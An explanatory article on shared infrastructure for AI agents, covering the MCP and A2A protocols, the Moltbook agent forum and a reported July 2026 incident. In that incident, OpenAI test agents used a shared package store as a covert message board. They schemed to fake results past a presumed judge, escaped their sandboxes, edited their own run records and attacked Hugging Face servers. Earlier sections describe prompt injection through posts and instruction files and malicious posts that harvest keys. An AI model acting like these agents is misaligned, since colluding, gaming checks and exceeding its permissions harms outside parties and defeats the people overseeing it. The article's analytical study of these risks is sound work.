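# Shared infrastructure for AI agents: posting, compute, human help and the risks of coordination

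## What is shared infrastructure for AI agents?

Shared infrastructure for AI agents is any service outside the agents that several of them use, whether or not it was built for them. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) running in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents write software, answer customers and search the web, using the same code repositories, computing clusters and help desks. An agent that writes to these services or uses up their capacity changes what the next agent finds.

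Shared infrastructure for AI agents is part of the study of multi-agent risk, the dangers that arise only when several AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. A shared service can affect more than one type of failure. For example, a message board can fix miscoordination but also make collusion possible.

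### How an agent runs and reaches a service

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the loop as planning, acting and observing the outcome, over and over. (They call the software that turns the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the added tools and memory; one word will do for both.)

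Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool, such as one that opens a file. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the file's contents to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model, which produces its next step. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the agent uses up its run budget, the amount of computation or time it may use. The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so any information needed later has to be saved in an outside store, where other agents with access can also read it.

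Many tools send requests to a service that someone else runs, using an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Every service has its own API, so each pairing of agent and service used to need a separate connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers one common format instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 and contributed it in December 2025 to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Under MCP, the owner of a service puts a server in front of it, and the agent's scaffold contains a client. The client can request a list of the server's tools, and it calls a tool by sending the tool's name and the necessary arguments. The sample request in the announcement of the July 2026 version calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". It also includes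 the name of the client software, "my-app", which identifies the program but not the person or company responsible for it.

The main MCP software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the same announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts usually include automated reinstallations, so the figure is better evidence of how many developers build on MCP than of how many agents are running.

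Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025, lets agents work with each other. An agent publishes a "card" listing its capabilities, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can do this without access to each other's internal state, so a firm's purchasing agent can deal with a supplier's agent without either firm revealing how its agent works. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let one agent verify another's identity cryptographically, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), though supporting it does not necessarily mean having deployed it.

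MCP and A2A are protocols, not shared services like a database or a message board, because they have no queue or page of their own for agents to use. They contribute to shared infrastructure indirectly. Once a service has an MCP server, any agent with a client and the right permissions can use it, so agents may end up working in the same place even if their makers never planned for them to meet.

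### Posting, compute and human help

A posting layer is a shared place where agents can write things that other agents can read. For example, one employee's AI assistant books a meeting room for ten o'clock on the office calendar, and a colleague's assistant sees that the room is taken and books it for eleven. Compute is processing power. A company's coding agents might all run their programs on the same test servers, for instance, and wait in a queue when the machines are busy. Human help means people whom agents can hire or ask. A customer-service agent may refer a refund request to a supervisor if it has no authority to grant the refund. This is escalation, which means passing a question, request or warning to a responsible person.

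A tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can respond to a call by requesting more input. The client then gets the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this feature in a comment on MCP because its tools could then confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it.

One service can do more than one of these jobs. Test servers supply compute, but if other agents can read their logs, they are also a posting layer, whether or not their owner intended it. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had set to work separately coordinated through a shared store of software packages.

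That store was an ordinary service. Others were built for agents, such as Moltbook, a public social network where agents post. Ordinary services probably matter more at present. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Even so, agents working for different employees could meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases. The researchers spoke to a selection of companies, so the finding is an impression of the market and doesn't show how common these patterns are. A figure from one firm also suggests that ordinary services matter. An executive at honeycomb.io told Model Context Protocol that agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries on its service.

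Services built for people have accounts, limits and records designed for human users. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) mention in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that opening a Gmail account requires a phone number, which is an obstacle for an agent acting alone. An agent with access to its user's existing account avoids this obstacle, and the operator (the organisation that runs the service) may see only an unusually busy customer.

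### The narrower idea of agent infrastructure

Chan and his co-authors define agent infrastructure more narrowly than shared services in general, as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare changing the agent itself, for example by training it, to sending drivers on a course, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts.

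Chan and colleagues give such infrastructure three functions:

- Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another party, as when identity binding links an agent to a legally identifiable person or company in the way a licence plate links a car to its owner.
- Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others, for instance by keeping their traffic in a channel apart from that of human users.
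- Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them, through incident reports or by undoing what an agent did.

Their catalogue of measures under these headings is largely a list of things to research and build.

The definition is based on purpose, and it expressly excludes systems that agents need for their basic operation, such as memory and cloud compute. This leaves out a good deal that matters for how agents affect one another. A computing cluster isn't meant to influence how agents interact, yet one agent's long job delays everyone else's. Conversely, a monitoring tool that one user attaches to one agent counts as agent infrastructure but isn't shared. Agent infrastructure and shared infrastructure therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish the "substrate", meaning whatever shared medium connects agents, from the infrastructure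 for agents that people build on top of it.

### Five properties of a shared service

Five questions describe any such service well enough to compare it with others. The answers below belong to an imaginary but unremarkable firm.

| Property | Office calendar | Test servers | Refund supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | All staff and their assistants | One team's coding agents | Every customer-service agent |
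| How much it can carry | More entries than anyone needs | Eight jobs at a time | About thirty requests an hour |
| How long it keeps what users write | Years | A week, for logs | As long as the case file |
| Who can see the activity | All staff | The team | The supervisor and an auditor |
| Who operates it | An outside software company | The firm's engineers | The customer department |

Some of these are harder to determine than the table suggests. A rule about who may use a service is only as good as the means of telling users apart, and Chan and colleagues point out that agents can write software that deals with the service in their place. Visibility depends on who is reading, since a log that supervisors can read and other agents cannot is very different from the reverse. The operator often decides capacity. Since July 2026, every MCP request sent over the web has had to name in its header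 the tool it calls, so an operator can ration calls to a particular tool without opening the messages. The operator's control also varies. Reid and colleagues observe that a firm fully controls the links between its own agents, that contracts or platform terms can govern links to another firm's agents, and that links to agents on the open web may have no governance at all.

Whether shared storage persists between runs can greatly affect a group of agents' chance of success. Suppose ten agents search, one after another, for the single setting out of a hundred that makes a faulty machine work. Each can run ten tests. Before starting, each agent reads a shared folder of settings already tried, avoids those, and then adds the ones it tests. If the operator empties the folder after every run, perhaps only to save disk space, each agent in effect picks ten settings at random and has a 10% chance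 of success. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the operator keeps the folder, the agents test all hundred settings between them and are certain to find the right one. The model, the instructions and the number of tests are the same in both cases.

Keeping the folder also carries a risk. Suppose the third agent tests the right setting, misreads the result and lists it as a failure. The seven remaining agents will all skip that setting and fail, whereas if the folder had been emptied, there would have been a 52% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

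### Coordination, collusion and failing together

The ten agents in the example adjust to traces that earlier agents left in a shared environment, without ever messaging each other. This is called stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects, such as ants that follow a scent left on the ground by earlier ants. Reid and colleagues count it among the ways agents become linked without direct communication. Even simple programs can be linked this way. Hammond and colleagues describe two pricing programs on Amazon that in 2011 kept responding to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million. Anyone who monitors only the messages between agents will miss links of this kind.

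Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another, through messages or traces, and people often want them to. Hammond and colleagues illustrate what happens when they don't. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left, then put both on the same road in simulation. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The test was small and used versions of GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. Still, greater driving skill would not have helped much, because each model was correctly following its own rule and the two had no way to settle on a common one in time.

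Collusion is coordination that harms third parties or breaks rules set by the agents' principals (the people or organisations they act for). If the hundred settings in the example were possible passwords to a stranger's account, using the same folder and dividing the work in the same way would be collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that the usual definitions also include secrecy, and that intent is hard to ascribe to simpler systems. Defining collusion by harm and rules avoids having to decide whether it must be secret or whether the agents intend it. Collusion is explicit when agents communicate about it and tacit when they only observe each other, though Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for agents whose communication looks very different from ours.

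Agents can also get in each other's way without coordinating. A bottleneck is a shared service whose capacity limits how fast everyone who depends on it can work. If test servers can check ten code changes an hour, a team of agents that writes a hundred an hour will still deliver only ten, and adding agents only lengthens the queue. The servers are then a common-pool resource, meaning that many can use them and each user leaves less for the rest. Hammond and colleagues would classify a fight over such a resource as conflict, since each agent may be serving its own principal well.

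Correlated failure occurs when many agents go wrong together because of a common cause. The cause may be a false entry in a folder they all read, an outage of a service they all need, or the model itself, since agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots. From the outside, correlated failure can look much like collusion. Reid and colleagues describe agents that respond independently to the same signal and produce a sudden surge, such as a mass withdrawal. Telling the two apart requires a record of what each agent had read before it acted. They also need different remedies, because cutting the agents off from one another stops collusion that depends on the connection but doesn't fix a flaw that every copy of the model carries.

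## What do agents do on a public board built for them?

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and people, at least officially, only watch. Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, opened it in late January 2026, and within days news stories described agents founding a religion and debating their own consciousness. Accounts can post, comment, vote posts up or down and open topic boards called "submolts". Most of this is public, so researchers could copy it in bulk, and at least seven groups have published analyses. They disagree about how many agents took part and how much of the writing came from people.

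### How an agent joins and takes part

Schlicht designed Moltbook around OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that runs continuously on its owner's computer and wakes the agent at intervals (the "heartbeat") to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins. The owner gives the agent a link to an instruction file, skill.md. The agent registers with a single API request, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then follows the file's instructions and adds an entry to its own checklist. After that, whenever a set interval has passed, it downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps listed there, such as looking at the feed, commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours at launch, and Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

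Outside text reaches the agent through heartbeat.md and through other users' posts. Moltbook's operator can edit heartbeat.md, and every agent on the schedule will carry out the new version at its next check. Other users can't edit the file, but the agent loads their posts into the same model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text, with no reliable barrier between them, so a sentence in a stranger's post can work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It matters more here than in an ordinary chatbot because OpenClaw agents can read files on the owner's computer, install new skills and run commands (10a Labs, *When Agents Talk*, 2026).

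How often agents check the site determines how many of them a post reaches. Suppose 10,000 agents check at evenly spread times, and a post stays at the top of the feed for an hour. If each agent checks every four hours, about 2,500 load the post. If each checks every 30 minutes, all 10,000 load it twice, without having to search for it or follow its author. Real agents check in less regularly, since their owners switch computers off and lose interest.

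Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for the effect of the instruction files. They compared 41 archived copies, found six changes, and measured activity on the site, usually for the seven days before and after each change. A limit on comments in January had no visible effect, but the other five changes appear to have mattered more.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts that got any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
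| 8 February | Limits on what an agent may do in its first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency on the main board | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
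| About 1 March | New checklist, with a line against posting merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The first row shows a bottleneck in the agents' own commenting: once they checked in more often, posts multiplied faster than comments did.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change what agents do and that soft guidance doesn't, unless it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The cap on new agents fits that conclusion well, but the other rows fit it less well. The line against needless posting is guidance, yet they credit it with cutting the number of posts by almost half. The cryptocurrency rule was also only a sentence in an instruction file, and the drop that followed it may have another cause. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a token craze on the site, in which agents published short machine-readable posts that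 counted as creating or trading tokens. It counts 356,389 of these posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. That day falls in the "before" week for the cryptocurrency rule, so the volume would probably have dropped without any rule. There was no comparison group of agents that kept the old files, so none of the five effects is secure, although an 88% fall on the first day under a numerical cap is hard to explain any other way.

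### Why the counts of agents differ

Moltbook's front page showed over 1.4 million agents within days of launch and about 2.8 million by March. These are registrations, and registering took almost no effort. Security researcher Gal Nagli wrote on X that he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report.

Researchers count accounts that did something in public, and their totals are far smaller. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest total, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the highest, about 185,000. The counts by Feng, Zerhoudi and 10a Labs fall in between, as do those in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026).

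| Study | Period (2026) | Accounts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 27,269 | 137,485 |
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | about 39,500 | 228,684 |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 55,932 | 226,938 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 | 1,312,238 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | 1,044,201 |

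Some of the spread comes from how long each study collected data. Price and colleagues found that 46% of their accounts acted exactly once, and that the median account's first and last actions were two and a half minutes apart. A longer window therefore counts more accounts even if no more agents are active at any moment. The number active at once is a better measure of how many agents a post can reach, and Zerhoudi and colleagues put its daily peak at 33,790, on 11 February.

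The rest of the spread in post counts comes from incomplete copying. Price and colleagues tried to collect every post over twelve days, but they have about a seventh as many as Zhang's group has for nine of those days. Feng's group counts more posts on 9 February alone than Li has for the fortnight around it, so the token posts must be largely absent from Li's data. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because "all posts" may mean mostly token posts in one dataset and mostly prose in another.

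### What the open database meant for authorship

A few days after the launch, Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The data showed that roughly 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of about 88 agents each. The outlet 404 Media found that an outsider could also post as any agent. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the exposed data included 1.5 million API keys (secret strings the server uses to verify which account is writing), more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Moltbook went offline, fixed the flaw and replaced all the keys.

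The name on a post written before that doesn't even establish whose agent was involved, so every finding about individual agents in the first days, such as who started a topic or who answered whom, is uncertain. New keys fixed only part of the problem, because an owner holds the agent's key and can still use it to send text to the site. 10a Labs notes that a person can solve the puzzle meant to keep people out, or have a language model solve it. Researchers who copy the public site can see which account sent a post, but not who held the key or whether a model or a person wrote the words.

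Zerhoudi and colleagues rely on the confirmation step on X, which was a crude form of identity binding. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to only one agent, and concluded that the board had no bot farms (large sets of accounts under one person's control). But 98.8% of those X accounts still had the default picture and their median number of followers was zero, which would also be true if one person had opened X accounts in bulk. Zhang and colleagues found signs of common control in 13.7% of the agent accounts they studied, such as numbered names, duplicate text or activity at the same hours. One group of 136 accounts had published the same token text 2,411 times. Duplicate text is strong evidence of common control, but activity at the same hours is weak evidence because agents on the same schedule will often be active together.

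### Telling people from schedules

Li tried to separate agents that ran on their schedule from agents that people prompted by hand. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, a measure called the coefficient of variation. Four gaps of four hours each give 0, while gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, which put 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts in the first group and 54.8% in the second. The remaining accounts, 82% of all those in the data, had too few posts to classify.

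The second group may not consist of people at keyboards, because Li assumes a four-hour schedule throughout and Moltbook changed the schedule in the middle of the period. An agent that posted at every check, every four hours for two days and then every half-hour for five, would score 1.1, and Li's method would call it human-influenced although no person had intervened. The gap left by the site's outage would have the same effect unless Li excluded it from the calculation. These effects seem to matter, since Li's autonomous share was 39.3% over the short window from 7 to 10 February.

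Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of the period they studied, counting both posts and comments. They found that 99 were irregular and that a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. They read irregular timing as a sign of automation, while Li reads it as a sign of a person. Nobody types that fast, so Zerhoudi's group must be right about the busiest accounts. An irregular account doesn't follow the heartbeat, and it may be run by a person typing or by a program that a person wrote.

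Li relies most on the outage as a natural experiment. Moltbook had replaced the keys, so every owner had to reconnect their agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, against 36.9% overall. This shows that accounts with attentive owners came back first, but those owners may well run fully automatic agents. The evidence is also inconsistent. Li reports elsewhere that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before people did. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times, on 31 January and 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was closed according to those times.

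For the paper's best-known result, Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had made headlines. Irregular accounts wrote the first posts on consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", the agents' lobster-themed religion. An account in the middle group wrote the first anti-human manifesto. The first authors on the other two themes, secret languages and talk of "my human", couldn't be classified, though Li traces "my human" to a suggestion in Moltbook's skill.md. Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15% of classifiable accounts were autonomous, so four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

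Li adds that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% after it. This would happen if people had been writing them and then lost interest, but a passing fad would produce the same drop. According to TechRadar's summary, CNBC also concluded that people were directing individual posts. People may therefore plausibly have written the famous posts, though Li's timing data add little evidence for this.

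Li's evidence of manipulation is firmer. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so the accounts are very unlikely to be unrelated. They wrote 32.4% of the comments Li had collected up to that point, but only 0.5% of later ones. Their share across the whole site was probably much smaller than 32.4%, because Zerhoudi's group recorded 2.2 million comments on one day that same week.

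### Much posting, little conversation

The studies agree that agents rarely answered each other. Reciprocity is the share of commenting relationships that run in both directions. Price and colleagues measured 1.0%, Li 1.1%, Feng's group 2.9%, Zerhoudi's 3.3% and Zhang's 4.1%. For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for followers on Twitter and 30 to 60% for online communities of people. In their data, no comment drew a reply in 85.6% of the threads that had comments, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. First comments came quickly, after a median of 55 seconds in their data and 16 seconds in Zhang's.

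Part of this flatness comes from how the researchers gathered their data. Moltbook's API gave Price and colleagues only direct comments on a post, and at most 100 of those, so their data contain no deeper replies. Zerhoudi's group also missed many nested replies and went back for full threads on only 7,243 busy posts. The 91.4% figure is the most vulnerable to this gap, because authors answer comments with nested replies, which the group's first pass tended to miss. The finding of low reciprocity is more reliable because five groups reached it with different data, although the API's limits affected their data too.

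The site's instructions explain some of the rest. Until March the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts, and by Zerhoudi's account the agents kept no memory between sessions, so they could not recognise earlier partners. Similarly, 63.4% of all posts went to "general", the board named in every code example in the instruction files. But when the new checklist made answering replies the first priority, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The change may have needed more time, since the data end four days later, or the agents may need more than an instruction.

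### Signs of a society

The argument that the agents formed a society rests more on what they posted than on who replied to whom. Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with social institutions and found about 100,000 mentions each for governance and the economy, along with 50 boards devoted to religion. They describe a community that moved from introductions to institutions to stability in under a week. But word counts don't show whether anyone followed a proposed rule, and 47.3% of new boards became inactive within an hour of opening.

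De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compare Moltbook with human sites statistically. A few accounts produce most of the activity, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades with time, much as on human sites. But upvotes and discussion size don't rise together in the same way as they do on human sites. The similarities are weak evidence of social life, because any feed that shows popular posts to more readers will concentrate attention on a few posts, whether the readers are people or agents.

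Feng and colleagues have the most direct evidence on both norms and rewards. They grouped the posts on each of 189 busy boards by similarity and asked a language model whether each group showed a shared convention. The model identified at least one on 130 of the boards. To check the model, they compared its results with a simple search for the token posts, which have a fixed format, and the two methods agreed almost perfectly. Fixed-format posts are easy to recognise, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model judges ordinary prose well. A recurring pattern can also come from the instruction files that all the agents share, rather than from agents learning it from one another.

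To look for enforcement, Feng and colleagues searched boards unrelated to cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the tokens, 305 of which complained about them. Some complaints appeared on boards the tokens had never reached. Agents or their owners evidently objected, but the same data contain nearly 600,000 token posts, and there is no sign that the objections reduced their number.

Feng's group reports that agents post more after a success, but the site's growth could produce this pattern without any response to reward. The group calculated what share of each account's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% among the accounts with the highest scores and fell to about 35% near the middle of the ranking, so only the top accounts posted more after their best post than before it. Attention was easier to get in the site's early days, when 90.1% of posts received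 comments, compared with 32.0% later. An account's best post therefore tended to come early and have many others after it. The researchers also report that posts resembled the agent's profile less after its best post in 71% of the accounts they could test. But they found that this resemblance declines over time anyway, and an agent's first post is often an introduction, which is bound to sound like its profile.

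Upvotes are a poor measure of what agents favoured. Zhang and colleagues report a post with 730,718 points in a period when they saw 27,269 active accounts. Inactive accounts may have supplied some of the votes, but another post described a flaw in the vote counter that let one agent vote many times. Zhang's group concludes that the site rewarded posts containing attacks because their average score was six times that of other posts. But four posts with enormous scores account for more than half of the attack posts' points, and three of them came from accounts in the group of four that Li caught flooding the site with comments, so fake votes explain the high average better than agents' preferences do.

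The recorded behaviour looks more like shallow broadcasting than a society. People steered it in the sense that they wrote the profiles and the schedule and, through Moltbook's files, much of the daily routine. Zhang's group found that posting peaked in North American and European business hours, though some of that may only mean that owners switch their computers off at night. It remains unproven that people composed most of the posts. Moltbook also does not show that agents are incapable of more than broadcasting, since nobody gave them a joint task or a reason to return to a conversation. Controlled experiments make it easier to settle whether agents develop their own conventions, because the researcher knows every agent's instructions.

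### Harmful posts and bursts

Posts can harm agents that only read them, so a board can spread harm even if agents seldom converse on it. 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and found 18.28% harmful. Most of these were merely manipulative in tone, the category in which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. The 3,378 outright malicious posts made up 1.48% of the total, and a security specialist checked them by hand. They fall into 74 classes, including attempts to collect passwords and keys and to make agents run commands on their owners' computers, route their traffic through a stranger's server or install untrusted skills. Much of the harmful material was on boards where agents discuss ordinary work, such as trading or automation, so an owner couldn't protect an agent simply by keeping it away from a few bad boards.

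Zerhoudi and colleagues used nearly the same definitions and labelled 7.2% of their items malicious. Their data include comments, and they assigned labels automatically by similarity to 44,376 examples. The two rates therefore don't directly conflict, but they show how much the figure depends on the method. The study also found that ten accounts had written 20.5% of the harmful content. Those accounts had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so other agents were not using downvotes to discourage harmful content as people do on a human forum.

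10a Labs also describes two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes, about 5,000 in the busiest minute. Per-account posting limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. Such a burst also pushes other posts down the feed, so an agent checking in at that moment loads mostly spam.

It is unknown how many agents acted on malicious posts. Zhang and colleagues classified the replies to attack posts and found that 4.9% went along with them, 7.5% warned against them or reported them, and 17.0% discussed them as philosophy. But an agent could agree in a reply without acting, or run a command without mentioning it. Any damage would be on the owners' machines, which none of these researchers could see. Information also leaked from agents onto the board. Zhang's group found 572 strings formatted like API keys in public posts and comments, though these weren't necessarily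 working keys.

### The sale to Meta

According to TechRadar, Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. The purchase gave one large company control of the file that every agent on the schedule downloads. At the time, the site claimed around 2 million posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analyse more than 4 million in the October 2026 revision of their paper, which suggests that agents kept posting after the sale. It is unclear whether they still behave as they did in February, because the latest dated sample among these studies, Zerhoudi's, ends the day before Meta's announcement.

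## How did agents meant to work alone come to coordinate through a shared package store?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a group of agents working separately on a security test. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, who had a message board but little reason to talk, these agents had a problem in common and no board for discussing it. About 1,200 of them came to exchange messages through a service for installing software, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

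Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents posted and quotes from their chains of thought, the text in which a model works out its next step. To research it, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

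### A software store that every agent could write to

The service was Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. It stores copies of software packages (ready-made pieces of code) and supplies them on request, downloading any it lacks from the internet. OpenAI ran its own installation so that agents could install packages without going online themselves. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

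All the sandboxes used the same store, however, and Artifactory doesn't separate one user's activity from another's, so an agent could see what others had fetched. The permission agents needed to install packages also let them create folders. Every other agent could read the folder names, which had room for a short message, so the store OpenAI had set up to supply software also let agents post messages to one another.

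The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, and it is hard to tell in advance which flaws are usable. On the evening of 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some of which could run for days. It ran them without the safeguards used in its commercial products, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

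### Earlier boards

OpenAI later traced the habit back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 17 June agents were also coordinating in both directions on a second installation of Artifactory.

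An internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as an improvised board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the store down. OpenAI replaced it with an empty one on 6 July, withdrew the shared login and blocked some kinds of request. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that a board existed or understand why it mattered, although their responders had described one little more than a week before.

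The repair closed the route agents had used to gain control of the store, but it did not stop them from creating folders. Security testing resumed on 7 July.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The agent that started the new board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. At about 16:00 UTC on 8 July, it found that it could create folders in the store. Over the next seven hours, it concluded that the flaw in its task could not yield the flag and noticed that many other agents were using the same store. At about 23:00, it created a folder and asked for ideas in the folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 had posted 1,953.

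OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01, seven hours before the time Wijk and colleagues give. The two sources probably define an entry differently, since 16:01 matches the time when PHASEONE10841 made its first test folders. Wijk and colleagues also found a smaller board in another part of the store, in use by about 17:00, which PHASEONE10841 had not seen. Agents thus came up with the idea of a board at least twice within hours, in a store that OpenAI had emptied two days earlier.

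By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. Wijk and colleagues sorted what they wrote by type, mostly from the opening words of each message:

| Type of entry, 7 to 13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers, ideas and other information | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Whole files | 5,161 |
| Holds, plans, claims of ownership | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

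The store held far more entries, about 1.2 million, because folder names are short and agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. At least 24,778 messages, about a third of those that weren't files, were replies that named a sender or an addressee. Agents on Moltbook rarely answered each other, but an agent in the store had a practical question that another agent might well be able to answer.

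In the first hours, the agents mostly discussed how to solve tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automatic judge would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI's set-up had no such judge, but most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into getting past one.

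This resembles the false entry in the shared folder. PHASEONE10841 passed the claim about the judge to its successor as an established fact. We can't attribute the mistake entirely to the board, though, because many agents ran on the same model and read the same paper, and might have made the same mistake alone.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 asked on the board for Hugging Face login details because a restricted dataset on the site looked useful. Another agent posted some the next day, and early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make the company's servers give out data they should have withheld. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing, and by that afternoon about 60% of the traffic concerned the attack. During the week, agents left their test environment and tampered with the records of their own runs. According to OpenAI, they ran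 commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Most of the other 500 probably didn't refuse, because they were not there when it happened. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some only briefly.

At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important organisers. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but don't know. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI discovered the activity through its alarms only on 19 July, and by then a later set of agents had found the board and adopted some of its customs.

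### What the investigators could check

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues saw the record of only one agent from before OpenAI replaced the store.

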